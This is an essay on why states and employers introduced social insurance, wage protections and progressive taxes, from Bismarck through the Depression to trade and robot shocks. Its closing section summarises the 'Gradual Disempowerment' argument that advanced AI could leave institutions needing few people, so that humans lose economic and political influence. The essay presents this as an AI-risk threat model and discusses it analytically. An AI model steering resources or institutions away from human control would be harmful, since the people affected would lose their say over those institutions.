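Sick pay began on the third day of illness, and the funds also paid for hospital care and maternity assistance (Deutschlandmuseum, *Health insurance!*). Officials enforced the law by comparing employers' records with the funds' membership lists and threatening to fine employers with uninsured workers (Smithsonian Magazine, *Bismarck Tried to End Socialism’s Grip*, 2017). *The German healthcare system* estimates that only about a tenth of the population had health insurance at first.

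Before 1884 an injured factory worker usually had to prove in court that his employer or a manager was to blame. Under the accident law he was compensated regardless of fault, but in return he generally lost the right to sue. The sickness funds supported him for the first thirteen weeks, so workers still bore much of the cost of minor injuries.

The pension law passed by only 185 votes to 165. Old-age pensions began at 70, and roughly three in ten of the men who reached twenty lived that long. Workers who became disabled could claim much earlier, and by 1914 far more people were drawing disability pensions than old-age pensions. Deutschlandmuseum's *The origin of statutory retirement insurance* says few people could collect a pension at 70 when average life expectancy was about 40, but that average was low mainly because so many children died young.

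Bismarck got less from social insurance than he wanted. He wanted the state to help pay for accident insurance so that workers would feel they owed the state their security, but the Reichstag refused. He also failed to win workers away from the Social Democrats, whose share of the vote rose from about 6 percent in 1881 to nearly 20 percent in 1890. The sickness funds even helped the party by giving many socialists paid posts and administrative experience. Mares (2003), in *The Sources of Business Interest in Social Insurance*, notes that employers ran accident insurance by themselves and held half the seats in the old-age scheme, but only a third in the sickness funds. Workers held the rest. Some historians think that insurance made the party less revolutionary in the long run, though it is hard to separate that effect from the effects of rising wages and the party's electoral success.

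Bismarck resisted stricter limits on working hours and Sunday work throughout these years. Industrialists found insurance much easier to accept because it compensated workers after they came to harm and left the owner in charge of the factory.

### Pensions and national insurance in Britain

The British government took an interest in its people's health in good part because the army needed fit recruits. In the decade to 1902, which included the Boer War, army doctors rejected more than a third of the men they examined. A government committee found no proof of general physical decline in 1904 but recommended feeding hungry schoolchildren and inspecting their health. Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals in 1906 and required medical inspections in 1907. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, visited Germany in 1908 and came back arguing that Britain should compete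 with it in social insurance as well as in armaments.

The need for soldiers and workers cannot explain the old-age pensions of 1908. People over seventy were too old to fight and of little use to employers, and most of the first pensioners were women, who had no vote. But many pensioners had sons who could vote and who would otherwise have had to support them, and local taxpayers were already paying to keep old people in workhouses. Charles Booth, a shipowner who had surveyed poverty in London, campaigned for pensions with the trade unions for about ten years. H. H. Asquith, Lloyd George's predecessor, promised them in April 1907. That July the Liberals lost one seat to Labour and another to an independent socialist, which made the promise harder to break.

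The pensions, unlike Germany's, required no contributions, but eligibility still depended partly on a judgement about usefulness. The Act excluded people who had habitually failed to work when they were able to.

The National Insurance Act of 1911 was much closer to the German model. Its health scheme provided a doctor for the insured worker but not for his wife and children, though it did include a maternity payment. This makes more sense as a way to get wage earners back to work than as a way to protect families. The Act also created the first compulsory national scheme of unemployment insurance. It began with industries such as building, shipbuilding and engineering, where the amount of work varied with the season or the state of trade.

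Some British employers had asked for social insurance. The historian Roy Hay found that Birmingham's chamber of commerce wanted a scheme modelled on Germany's several years before Lloyd George introduced his. The laws may therefore have been passed for employers' benefit.

### How firms could gain

In Mares's account, workers are reluctant to learn a trade that an injury or a slump could make worthless. Insurance that replaces a good part of a skilled worker's wage reduces that risk, so an employer who needs skilled workers may be willing to help pay for it.

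Firms want different kinds of insurance. A firm that runs its own scheme can reserve the benefits for the workers it most wants to keep, but it carries all their risks itself. A national scheme spreads the risks across firms but leaves each firm with little control. Mares therefore predicted that large firms with skilled workers would care most about control, while firms in dangerous industries would want to share their risks with firms in safer ones.

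The German accident figures show how much dangerous industries could gain from sharing accident costs. Mares reports 261 deaths a year per 100,000 workers in mining, 160 in steel and only 18 in textiles, paper and leather. Suppose a mine and a textile mill employ equal numbers, pay the same wages and have accident costs proportional to these death rates. If both pay into one fund at the same rate, each pays as if it had 139.5 deaths per 100,000 workers, the average of the two. The mine's costs fall by 47 percent, and the mill's rise to nearly eight times their previous level.

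Employers' positions largely matched this arithmetic. Mares uses the minutes and petitions of employers' associations to show that German iron and steel producers supported compulsory accident insurance at a single rate for everybody, and wanted farm workers included. Cotton manufacturers in southern Germany complained that they would be paying for the steelmakers. French coal owners also asked for a law covering all occupations, while French farmers protested that they could not afford it. Small firms worried mainly about the cost. When Prussian officials surveyed 61 chambers of commerce, more than half objected to the expense, and only five complained that employers would have no say in running the scheme.

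The 1884 law gave the steelmakers only part of what they wanted. Employers ran the insurance, but each industry had its own association, and these charged more for dangerous work. Farms and cotton mills therefore did not subsidise heavy industry.

The political scientist Peter Swenson gave another reason for employers to support social insurance: it can impose the same costs on their rivals. If one firm spends 5 percent of its wage bill on pensions and a competitor spends nothing, a compulsory 5 percent contribution costs the first firm nothing extra and removes the competitor's advantage. The pottery firms that asked for a child labour law in 1863 reasoned the same way. In *Capitalists against Markets* (2002), Swenson argued that capitalists were essential allies of the American welfare state in the 1930s, and that Sweden's Social Democrats sought reforms that employers were already willing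 to accept. In *Varieties of Capitalist Interests* (2004), he adds that the New Deal Democrats passed landmark social insurance laws while depending on capitalists for money, which is puzzling if business simply opposed them.

### Korpi's reply

In *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States*, Korpi (2006) defended his power resources theory, which attributes social policy mainly to the strength of workers' organisations. He argued that Mares and Swenson had mistaken employers' consent to social insurance for wanting it. He distinguished protagonists, who put a reform on the agenda, from consenters, who accept it once others have made it likely, and antagonists, who keep opposing it. An employer who bargains over the details of a pension law may only be trying to limit the harm to its business.

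Both of his opponents had supplied evidence for this. Mares concluded that employers in France and Germany "were not 'agenda setters'", except on disability insurance in Germany in the 1880s. Swenson wrote that employers in Sweden and America were "rarely the initiating or driving force". In *The Politics of Social Risk* (2003), Mares had also distinguished alliances in which employers and unions both supported their first choice from those in which one side settled for its second.

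Korpi compared the kinds of insurance that governments introduced. If employers wanted workers to invest in skills, they should have especially favoured unemployment insurance, because losing a job can make a specialised skill worthless. If they cared mainly about labour costs, they should have resisted it most, because it can raise wages. In the earlier wage example, a worker the firm could not replace earned 70 when his fallback income was 40. Unemployment benefit that raised his fallback to 50 would raise his wage to 75. Accident insurance has no such effect, because a healthy worker cannot refuse a bad offer and live on an injury pension.

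European countries usually legislated for accidents first and unemployment last. Korpi ranked the three short-term programmes by when each country introduced them, and accident insurance averaged 1.2, sickness insurance 2.2 and unemployment insurance 2.8. Benefits were also highest for accidents and lowest for unemployment in countries such as Germany and Sweden, where employers and unions coordinate closely and skills are supposed to matter most. Between 1950 and 1990, an average production worker who was off work for 26 weeks received 71 percent of normal take-home pay after an accident, 65 percent when sick and 47 percent when unemployed.

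These figures fit Korpi's account but do not prove it. Unemployment is harder to insure than injury, because slumps put many people out of work at once and officials cannot easily tell whether a claimant is looking for work. A government might therefore have left unemployment insurance until last even if it ignored employers' wishes.

The records of what employers did in private are more revealing, and they cast doubt on Swenson's argument that large Swedish exporters were content with the Social Democrats from the 1930s onwards. Korpi cites archival research showing that the heads of Sweden's five largest multinationals formed a secret Directors' Club, which worked from 1933 to 1953 to get the Social Democrats out of office. From the 1940s, business leaders also channelled money from the employers' conflict funds to the Conservative and Liberal parties. Employers then fought the supplementary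 pension reform that passed by one vote in 1959.

Germany in the 1880s is the best case for the other side. In 1880 Louis Baare, who ran a large steelworks in Bochum, sent the government a plan for compulsory accident insurance that influenced the first bill. But the Reichstag had been discussing whether to make employers liable for more accidents, so Baare was also weighing the cost of insurance against the possible cost of wider liability. Paster points out in *Bismarck’s social reforms* that the industrialists' federation, to which Baare belonged, supported the laws while refusing to deal with unions and treating Social Democracy as a revolutionary danger. *The Role of Business in the Development of the Welfare State* argues that employers accepted more than a century of German reforms to contain unrest and more radical plans.

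Paster (2011), in *German employers and the origins of unemployment insurance*, found that industrial employers first opposed the insurance and eventually endorsed it. They had needed skilled workers even while they opposed it, but after 1918 unions were far stronger and the state was already paying relief to the unemployed. Germany adopted the insurance in 1927. In March 1930, with unemployment rising, a party close to heavy industry refused to accept higher contributions, and the coalition government fell.

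Korpi is therefore more accurate about who started most of these reforms, while Mares better explains what employers tried to gain from them. Employers were willing to accept insurance that kept workers healthy and replaced lawsuits, and their consent made such laws much easier to pass and enforce.

### War and taxes on the rich

Military need was a reason to protect workers even before Bismarck. In 1828 a Prussian general reported that the industrial districts of the Rhineland could not supply their share of fit recruits, and in 1839 Prussia banned factory work for children under nine and limited it for those under sixteen. The eleven-year delay suggests that recruits were not the government's most urgent concern, and officials also wanted the children in school. In the twentieth century, however, armies took so many men that their service could affect the whole tax system.

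Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argued that mass warfare did more than electoral democracy to raise taxes on the rich. Conscription took mostly young men without property, while many wealthy people stayed at home and some profited from war contracts. Labour movements could argue that a state which conscripted men should conscript wealth too. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. France introduced its income tax in the same period with a top rate of 2 percent, which reached 50 percent in 1920.

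Scheve and Stasavage tested the argument by comparing countries that mobilised large armies with others that did not. They later extended the work to inheritance taxes in 19 countries over two centuries and again found that mass war mattered more than the vote, according to the political science website Good Authority. The economist Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about top income tax rates. She defines a mass mobilisation war as one in which more than 2 percent of the population serves, according to her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

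War also makes governments need more money, so they might tax the rich simply because the rich have it, but they can tax bread and beer instead. At the height of the wars against Napoleon, Britain had roughly 400,000 men in its regular army and navy, or about 2 percent of the population. Few of those men could vote. Britain did tax incomes, but at no more than 10 percent, and Parliament abolished the tax in 1816. This is only one case, but it suggests that people who sacrifice in war have a strong claim on the rich only if they also have some political power.

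*War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020), a study of up to 18 countries, found another condition. Mass war raised taxes on the rich only where they lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose property in a war, which gives them their own reason to resist taxation. Comparisons between countries are also limited because those that fought the same war differed from neutral ones in many ways besides conscription. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) points out that comparing national tax rates cannot show whether the demands of people who had suffered caused the tax increases.

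Researchers have studied spending less systematically than taxation. In *Mass Warfare and the Welfare State* (2017), Herbert Obinger and Klaus Petersen separated the effects of preparing for war, fighting it and dealing with its aftermath. Before a war, governments may want healthier recruits. During the war, they need loyalty at home and gain new powers to tax and administer. Afterwards, they have to support the victims. About 2.7 million German soldiers came home from the First World War with some disability, and the dead left more than half a million widows.

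Returning soldiers could also be dangerous. At the end of 1918 the British government began paying unemployed ex-servicemen 24s a week, and soon raised this to 29s. The 1911 insurance scheme had offered 7s, so this was a large increase even though prices had roughly doubled. In 1920 Parliament extended unemployment insurance to most manual workers outside farming and domestic service.

Obinger and Petersen compared warring, occupied and neutral countries, and called their statistical evidence preliminary. Obinger and Carina Schmitt later found that countries hit harder by the First World War tended to adopt unemployment insurance sooner. These studies are limited to about twenty rich countries and two world wars, and many of those countries copied one another's laws.

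The need for soldiers does not easily explain social insurance in neutral countries such as Sweden, which built one of the largest welfare states without fighting in either world war. Switzerland fits this explanation better because, although it stayed neutral in the Second World War, it needed soldiers and kept much of its army mobilised. From 1940 it used a levy on employers and employees to replace part of conscripts' lost wages, and it financed the national old-age pension that began in 1948 in the same way.

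### Schools for industry or for obedience

Governments also put children in school long before most of their parents could vote. The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued in *Das Human-Kapital* (2006) that industrialists came to support public education because educated workers made new machinery more productive. Suppose schooling a child costs £10 and later adds £15 to what any employer can earn from the child's work. An employer who pays for it alone may lose the worker to a rival, and poor parents cannot borrow the £10. If the government taxes everybody to pay for it, employers and workers can share the £5 gain.

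Galor and Moav tested this on the Education Act of 1902, which set up a public system of secondary schools in England and Wales. MPs were more likely to vote for it if they represented areas where industry used more skilled labour. The test is useful, but the votes may also reflect a bitter dispute between the parties over the Act's use of local tax money for church schools.

Their theory explains primary schooling less well. Frederick the Great ordered Prussian children to attend school in 1763, decades before Prussia had much industry to supply with workers, although enforcement was poor for a long time. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan collected data on 109 countries over two centuries and reported in 2021 that state-controlled primary schooling emerged, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries, most children already had access to it before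 democracy arrived.

Paglayan argues that rulers wanted schools to teach obedience, especially after violence had frightened them. In a 2022 study, she found that governments in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after civil wars. Chile did so after its civil war of 1859 and made more effort in the provinces that had rebelled. A government concerned only with skills would have had little reason to favor those provinces. Her evidence better explains why governments built schools than what effects the schools had. Rulers could not easily teach children to read a catechism without also enabling them to read a socialist newspaper later.

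In both theories, people in power expected to benefit from schooling children, and each theory may be right about different schools. Rulers who feared disorder had good reason to pay for a few years of reading, religion and discipline, while secondary and technical schools came later and were more useful to industry.

### What protectors must need

Rulers and employers who depend on people may still coerce them instead of protecting them. Slaveholders depended completely on the labour of the people they enslaved, and used force to get it. A ruler or employer has reason to care for people only when force works badly or costs more, as it does with a skilled worker who can leave or a conscript who has to fight with some conviction. Protecting the wider population also requires a need for many people, because an army that needs only 5,000 specialists can pay them well and ignore everyone else's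 health.

Scheve and Stasavage's account of taxation suggests what happens when such a need declines. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of their book, says supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of the world wars faded. Canadians for Tax Fairness, summarizing the same argument, adds that new technology has led to wars with smaller armies, which makes it harder to demand taxes as compensation for service. Capital had also become easier to move abroad by the time top rates fell sharply in the 1980s, so the end of mass armies is at most part of the explanation.

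Pensions and health insurance largely survived the end of conscription because millions of voters had come to rely on them. Protections that rulers introduce because they need something from people can therefore outlast that need if people have gained other leverage. Without it, people remain protected only while those in power need their work, taxes, military service or consent. A government that lives on oil revenue may need little from them except that they stay quiet.

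## When protection comes late, fails or turns authoritarian

Protection can take decades to arrive, and market growth does not always help workers in the meantime. British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but the average real wage, or what pay can buy, rose by only 12 percent. In constant prices, a worker who earned 10s a week in 1780 would have earned about 11s 2d by 1840, compared with 14s 7d if pay had kept up with output. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Over the next sixty years wages grew faster than output, by 123 percent against 90 percent, and made up most of the lost ground, though someone who had started work at ten in 1800 was already fifty when this recovery began.

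### Why wages lagged

In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital scarce and so very profitable. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved much of their profits and built more mills and railways, until there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology. After that, wages rose along with output.

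If this is right, the countermovement did little to end the pause. Wages began to recover around 1840, when most workers had no vote and unions had no secure legal position. Parliament had limited children's hours by then, but it had also cut poor relief. Polanyi could answer that most of the pause came before 1834, when he thought the labour market began, but people who lived on wages before then still had to wait for them to rise.

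Economic historians disagree about how large the pause was. Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth than Allen does, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen finds neither estimate convincing. But he calculates profits by subtracting wages and rent from national income, so any error in his wage estimates also changes his profit figure.

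Nicholas Crafts raised another objection in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*. He argued that labour's share of national income changed little, because the goods workers made became cheaper compared with the goods they bought. If a spinner makes 50 percent more yarn but the price of yarn falls by a third, his employer takes in no more money than before. If bread costs the same, the spinner is no better fed, and the gains go to whoever buys yarn. Allen had checked his results in current prices and still found that labour's share fell, from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, though this fall is smaller than his main estimates show. On either account, workers' living standards rose much less than their output.

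### Gold and political deadlock

Polanyi thought that protection created a new danger once it did arrive. Unions, tariffs and business cartels made wages and prices slow to fall, while the gold standard sometimes required them to fall quickly. Under that system a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, which also fixed its exchange rate with every other gold currency. The difficulty this caused for an exporting firm can be written as

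e × P = w + c + r

Here P is the world price of the product in foreign money, and e is the exchange rate, or how much home currency one unit of foreign money buys. The cost of labour is w, c covers materials, rent and interest, and r is the profit investors could get elsewhere.

Suppose e is 1, P is 100, w is 60, c is 30 and r is 10. If a slump cuts the world price to 80 and other costs stay the same, labour costs have to fall from 60 to 40, or investors will take their money out. A government could instead let its currency lose a fifth of its value, which would raise e to 1.25 and bring the firm's income back to 100. The firm could then keep paying 60 for labour, although imported materials and foreign debts would cost more.

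The gold standard ruled out this second course. It also limited relief for the unemployed, because people might fear for the currency and demand gold if a central bank lent freely or a government borrowed for public works. Polanyi listed labour parties that left office "to save the currency", in Austria in 1923, Belgium and France in 1926 and Germany in 1931. He was wrong about the German date, since the Social Democrats had left the government in March 1930. In Britain, the Labour cabinet split over cutting unemployment benefit in August 1931. The government that replaced it made the cuts but still left gold in September.

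By the 1920s, in Polanyi's account, workers were strong in parliament and owners were strong in industry. Each side could obstruct the other, but neither could run the country alone. When the slump came, people feared that both production and government would stop, and some accepted fascism as a way out. Fascism kept private industry going but destroyed unions and elections. Polanyi thought fascists depended less on how many followers they had than on sympathisers in high office. He blamed economic liberals for blocking gentler remedies, and wrote that this made the victory of fascism "practically unavoidable".

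### Germany from 1930 to 1933

Heinrich Brüning became chancellor in March 1930 and governed largely by emergency decree. He raised taxes and cut benefits, public salaries and wages. According to Ho, Lin and Yeh's *The Borchardt Hypothesis*, national output fell by 26 percent between 1928 and 1932, and unemployment rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. Public spending per person fell by 29 percent in two years, or by about 10 percent after allowing for lower prices. The Nazis won less than 3 percent of the vote in 1928, 18.3 percent in September 1930 and 37.3 percent in July 1932.

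The cuts hit some places harder than others, so researchers can test whether they helped the Nazis. Galofré Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* that they did. Each standard deviation of extra austerity, roughly the difference between a typical place and one hit distinctly harder, added two to five percentage points to the Nazi vote share, according to Naked Capitalism's repost of their article (2020). They found similar results when they compared neighbouring districts on either side of a state border. The effect is substantial but much smaller than the rise in the Nazi vote, and comparisons between districts cannot measure what austerity did to the country as a whole.

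Gary King and colleagues found in 2008 that the Nazis did best among people who were poor but still had work, such as shopkeepers and small farmers, while unemployed workers turned more to the Communists. The working poor still had something to lose. In a programme of May 1932, the Nazis promised to preserve social insurance and offer cheap loans to settlers on the land.

The historian Knut Borchardt argued in 1979 that the gold standard left Brüning almost no choice, because nobody would lend to Germany and treaties restricted its central bank. Ho and colleagues tested this with a model of the German economy. They estimate that letting the currency float would have halved the fall in output, with inflation never above 5 percent a year. Floating would also have made Germany's foreign debts harder to pay, so they think it would have achieved little unless creditors agreed to ease those debts.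 Their model cannot show how a public that remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 would have reacted.

Brüning's own conduct is stronger evidence against Borchardt, and partly against Polanyi too. Gold constrained him, but he cut further than it required. In July 1931 Germany introduced exchange controls, which restricted the movement of money out of the country. The government could then have spent more with less risk to the currency, but Ho and colleagues note that Brüning went on cutting. He may have believed in sound money for its own sake, or hoped that German misery would persuade the Allies to end reparations, the payments they had imposed after the First World War.

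The last months fit Polanyi's account of fascist power better. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, introduced modest job programmes, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 percent in November 1932. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor in January 1933 because conservatives around him expected to use the Nazis for their own ends. The new government started large public works and rearmament, and unemployment was back to its 1928 level by 1936. In May 1933 the government also seized the unions' offices and gave officials the power to set wages, which left workers with no means of bargaining. Jews and political opponents lost the right to any protection.

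De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, studied 171 elections in 28 countries and found that long slumps increased the far-right vote, as Polanyi would have expected. Communists made no comparable gains across these countries. Slumps increased the far-right vote most in countries that had lost the First World War, had little experience of democracy or made it easy for small parties to enter parliament. The link with defeat contradicts Polanyi's claim that fascism had as little to do with the war as with national character.

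### Sweden leaves gold

Sweden gave up the gold standard on 27 September 1931, a week after Britain. The Swedish central bank then tried to keep consumer prices steady, and succeeded for about five years. The Swedish and American figures below come from Jonung's *The Depression in Sweden and the United States* (1981), and the German ones from Ho and colleagues.

| Country | Link to gold | Fall in national output or income | Fall in industrial production |
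|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Left in September 1931 | 10 percent, 1929–33 | 21 percent, 1929–32 |
| Germany | Kept its gold parity, with exchange controls from July 1931 | 26 percent, 1928–32 | 41 percent, 1928–32 |
| United States | Left in 1933 | About a third, 1929–33 | 46 percent, 1929–32 |

Other countries show the same pattern. In *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, Bernanke and James cite earlier evidence by Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs that countries that left gold recovered faster. But leaving did not prevent hardship. In Sweden, which had left gold, 23 percent of union members were out of work in 1933.

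That spring the Social Democrats, who led a minority government, made a bargain with the Agrarian Party that Swedes called the "cow trade". Farmers got higher prices for their produce, and workers got public works and better unemployment relief. Carleton College's *Adjustment to the Great Depression in the Democratic Corporatist Countries* lists similar alliances of workers and farmers in Denmark and Norway. Jonung thinks the extra public spending had little effect on the recovery. But the bargain gave farmers a reason to support a democratic government, while many Protestant farmers in Germany were voting for the Nazis.

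Sweden's experience is not proof that leaving gold saves democracy, because Sweden had also stayed out of the First World War and owed no reparations. Jonung adds that it had suffered an even worse depression in the early 1920s, mainly because it was forcing prices down to restore its currency's pre-war gold value, and no fascist government followed. Japan left gold in December 1931 and recovered quickly, but the army's hold on its politics tightened. The United States had the deepest slump of the three countries in the table and remained a democracy. The gold standard made protection harder to provide, and the outcome then depended on whether parties could still make bargains and whether people in high office wanted democracy to survive.

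### The price of protecting alone

Competition between countries can hold back social protection even without the gold standard. In the exporter's equation, foreign rivals help set the price, and investors who can move their money set the minimum profit. If one country adds 5 to its firms' labour costs to pay for pensions, those firms must become more productive, pay lower wages or lose business. If every country does the same, the world price can rise from 100 to 105 and no country's firms fall behind. But no authority could impose the cost on every country the way a parliament can impose it on every firm at home.

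Governments tried to replace that missing authority with treaties. In 1919 the new International Labour Organization adopted an agreement to limit industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. France agreed to be bound only if Britain and Germany also ratified, and neither did.

Money moves faster than trade, and its flight from a country can hurt the government within days. Polanyi wrote that "the financial market governs by panic." His example was Léon Blum's French government, which took office in 1936 promising reforms for workers, but on condition that it would not stop gold from leaving the country. He thought the condition crippled its programme from the start.

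Countries could also protect themselves at one another's expense. A tariff saves jobs at home by taking customers from producers abroad. Polanyi argued that the tariffs of the late nineteenth century contributed to imperialism by pushing the great powers to seek markets in regions that could not put up tariffs of their own. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, found that countries that stayed on the gold standard in the 1930s used tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls more than countries that left it. They restricted imports because they could not lower their exchange rates.

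Countries can still protect their people despite this pressure. The economist Dani Rodrik found in 1998 that countries more open to trade tended to have larger governments, perhaps because their people wanted more insurance against foreign shocks. Small trading nations such as Sweden and Denmark built some of the most generous welfare states. They relied heavily on taxing wages and consumption, which are harder to move abroad than capital. Competition may therefore affect who pays for protection more than how much of it there is.

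### Embedded liberalism

Towards the end of his book, Polanyi hoped that governments would cooperate in economic matters while each organised its own society as it wished. The political scientist John Ruggie argued in 1982 that the Western powers had built something like this order after the Second World War, and he called it embedded liberalism. It encouraged trade between many countries, unlike the economic nationalism of the 1930s, but it also expected governments to protect employment at home, which the gold standard had not done.

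The Bretton Woods agreement of 1944 fixed exchange rates but let countries change them when they had a lasting problem. The new International Monetary Fund could lend to a country that was temporarily short of foreign money, so that the country did not have to cut spending at once. Governments could also restrict movements of capital, which let them set their own interest rates while keeping a fixed exchange rate. Without such restrictions, a country whose interest rates are lower than those abroad loses money until it can no longer hold its exchange rate. Countries on the gold standard had given up control over interest rates, but under Bretton Woods they gave up the free movement of money instead. A separate trade agreement in 1947 began to reduce tariffs, with exceptions for industries that imports were seriously harming.

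Western Europe combined expanding trade with low unemployment and growing welfare states for about 25 years. The arrangement Ruggie described helped make this possible, as did rapid growth after wartime destruction and fear of communism. It mostly benefited rich countries, and many poorer ones could do little to protect their own people. It also fell short of what Polanyi had wanted, because labour and land were still bought and sold. The exchange-rate system broke down between 1971, when the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold, and 1973.

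### The missing countermovement after 1980

Britain abolished its exchange controls in 1979, and most other rich countries followed over the next fifteen years or so. Governments also sold state industries, deregulated finance and, in some countries, restricted unions. France tried a different course in 1981, when François Mitterrand's Socialist government raised the minimum wage and social benefits while its neighbours were cutting back. Imports rose and money left the country, putting the government under pressure similar to what Blum had faced. After three devaluations in eighteen months, it turned to austerity in 1983 to stay in the European exchange-rate system.

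Earlier movements had reversed the reforms of the nineteenth century, but none reversed these, and competition between states does not fully explain why. In *The Power of Market Fundamentalism* (2014), Fred Block and Margaret Somers put more weight on ideas. They argued that free-market thinkers revived the old charge against Speenhamland, that helping the poor makes them poorer. They also argued that the reforms replaced old rules on property, finance and labour with new ones, and so did not free markets from government. If they are right, opponents of the reforms were arguing against a "free market" that did not exist.

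The philosopher Nancy Fraser asked in 2013 why the financial crisis of 2008 had produced no countermovement like that of the 1930s. She thought unions were too weak to lead one and national governments could no longer control global finance. She also pointed to movements for emancipation, a third force that Polanyi had left out of his account of markets and social protection. Feminists and anti-racists had good reason to distrust the old protections, many of which assumed a male breadwinner or excluded Black workers. Some therefore welcomed the market as a way out of dependence on husbands or officials.

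Burawoy sees scale as the main obstacle. He distinguishes three waves of market expansion. Workers answered the first with local organisation and the second with social rights guaranteed by national states. The third began in the 1970s and turns nature into a commodity, along with labour and money. He thinks it needs a worldwide response, and he has accused more hopeful scholars of assuming that one must come.

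All three tend to understate how much protection survived. Public social spending in rich countries rose from about 15 percent of national income in 1980 to about 20 percent in 2019, though partly because populations aged. The political scientist Paul Pierson found in 1994 that even Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan had trouble cutting large programmes, because so many voters depended on them. Protection that relied on strikes did worse. Union membership in rich countries fell from about 30 percent of employees in 1985 to about 16 percent by the late 2010s. The programmes that governments did cut tended to serve people with little political power. In 1996 the United States ended its guarantee of cash aid to poor families, most of them single mothers and their children, but left old-age pensions alone.

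### Imports, robots and votes

American manufacturing workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports got little protection from either kind of leverage. In 2013 the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to that competition. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker, household wage income fell by about $550 a year per adult, while government benefits rose by only about $58 per person.

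These losses affected elections, though not always in the same direction. In a 2020 paper with Kaveh Majlesi, the three economists found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. In elections to Congress, exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to choose a conservative Republican, while exposed areas without a white majority became more likely to choose a liberal Democrat. They called their evidence "strong though not definitive". Justin Pierce, Peter Schott and their co-authors found that exposed counties at first moved towards Democrats, who were at that time more likely than Republicans to vote for limits on imports. Hardship may lead voters to look for protection without determining which party they turn to.

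Robots can have similar effects. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They used characteristics such as age, sex and education to estimate which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. If they had used current jobs, someone who had lost a factory job to a robot and now drove a van would have seemed unaffected. People more exposed by this measure were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for their views on immigration and tradition. But education and sex also influence votes for reasons unrelated to robots, and statistical controls may not remove all of that influence.

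Estimates of whether such shocks decided an election call for particular caution. Autor and his colleagues calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen calculated that she would have won the same states if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Donald Trump won each of them by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have been decisive.

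Financial crises have a clearer effect over a longer period. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 democracies between 1870 and 2014 and found that the far-right vote rose by about 30 percent on average after a crisis, for example from 10 percent of the vote to 13. Ordinary recessions had no such effect.

Voters may also reward protection that does not work. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Anne Beck, found in 2024 that the tariffs Trump introduced in 2018 and 2019 had not raised employment in the protected industries, and that foreign retaliation had reduced employment, mainly in farming. People in the areas with the most tariff protection still became more likely to vote for him in 2020.

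## The argument that advanced AI would remove human leverage

American factory workers who lost their jobs to imports or robots could still vote, and employers still needed most of their neighbours. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might leave employers needing almost no one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people would then gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever attacked anyone or disobeyed its owners. They start from the claim that institutions have treated people tolerably well largely because those institutions could not run without people.

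### From dependence to disempowerment

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate influence shrinks too.
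4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Money buys political and cultural influence, and political power brings in money, so a loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely.
6. In the end people could no longer command resources or influence what happens, perhaps to the point where they could not keep themselves alive.

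Buying coffee illustrates the second step. People in rich countries can nearly always buy a cup. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because customers have money, and most customers get that money by working. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 percent of national output for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and growers would have less reason to produce coffee for people who could not pay for it.

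Market compulsion could bring about this outcome even if nobody wants it. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI decide, and may lose its customers. A government that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind a foreign power that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers have to pay minimum wages and social insurance contributions for people but not for AI. If a firm pays 50 for a clerk's wage and another 10 for his contributions, it saves 5 by replacing him with an AI system that costs 55, even though the system costs more than his wage. Unless governments tax AI in a similar way, the protections that workers won will give employers another reason to replace them. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

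People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose the economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000, and the share that households spend falls from 70 percent to 14 percent. Their spending doubles from 70 to 140, but the other 860 goes wherever AI systems and their owners direct it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs. Data centres and automated factories also use land and energy. If competition for these raises the price of food and housing fivefold, households with twice the money can buy less than half as much food and housing as before.

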